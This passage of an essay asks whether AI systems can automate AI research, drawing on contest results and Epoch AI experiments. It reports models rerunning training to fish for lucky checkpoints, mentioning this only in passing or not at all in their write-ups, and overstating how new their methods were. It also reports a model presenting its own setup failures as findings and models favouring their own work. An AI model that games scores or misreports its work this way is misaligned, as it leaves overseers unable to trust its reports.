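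Progress on a fixed score may also favour certain kinds of idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, human researchers introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights, and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The post distinguishes deep contributions like this one from other kinds of optimization. It also describes an AI system that made a piece of code for chips more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In the training contest, comparing the size of human and AI gains would be unfair to the AI systems, because people had already made many of the easy improvements before AI contributions began.

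Mathematical proofs provide an even firmer signal than running times. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step, so a program can check its own proofs without human help. But the checker accepts a proof that 7 + 5 = 12 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. When a program proves a conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for decades, they have already decided that the result is worth having. AM chose its own conjectures and could not prove any of them. Even a program that invents new concepts and proves theorems about them may still have no good way to tell which theorems matter.

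### Whether language models can judge research

Claims of autonomy can blur the difference between running an experiment and deciding whether it was worth running. In 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had trained a smaller model, Luna, from only a short prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found suitable settings, selected the computer chips and ran the training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. Running a training procedure without help is impressive, but inventing a better one also requires judgment about which ideas to pursue and which results to believe.

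The research organization Epoch AI tested the harder task in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

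On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its version took longer to train, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for this. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Even if a method adds nothing, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average when scores have a standard deviation of one point.

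Fable 5 described its own repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. The scores were grounded, but the models misused them, and someone had to read the records to find out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of automating it.

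Two newer models seemed to know the human method from their training data but still failed to match its results, so judgment about ideas was not the only obstacle. Owen and Bye stressed how fast the models were improving and planned to repeat the test.

Epoch's staff have also given AI models parts of their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the best models met about 65 per cent of the requirements for human work. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that makes this mistake could draw the wrong lesson from its own experiments, as Eurisko did with energy guns.

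Hong (2026) reported the November results, which covered newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

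That last fault would be especially harmful in a program that selected its own modifications. A bias towards its own work could lead it to keep changes that made it worse, and the next version might have the same bias. Using a different model as the judge would help only if that model didn't also prefer the program's work. Still, Epoch's standard is high, and a program could fall well short of a good employee and still judge well enough to improve slowly, especially if it could test many ideas with little time or compute.

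Other results suggest that some kinds of research judgment are improving sooner than others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The paper also cites more optimistic analyses, in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. These findings may be compatible, since choosing the next experiment within a project is easier to score than choosing what to study.

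Automated reviewers have not yet removed the need for outside checks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an AI reviewer of research papers could not be trusted on its own. Reviewers who also examined the material behind the papers found three kinds of failure. The study concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck, so running the same systems for longer would probably not have fixed these failures.

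Models may at least be becoming more honest about their results, which would make their experiments easier to trust. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In his morning work, Lenat also had to judge whether heuristics that were free of tricks were worth keeping.
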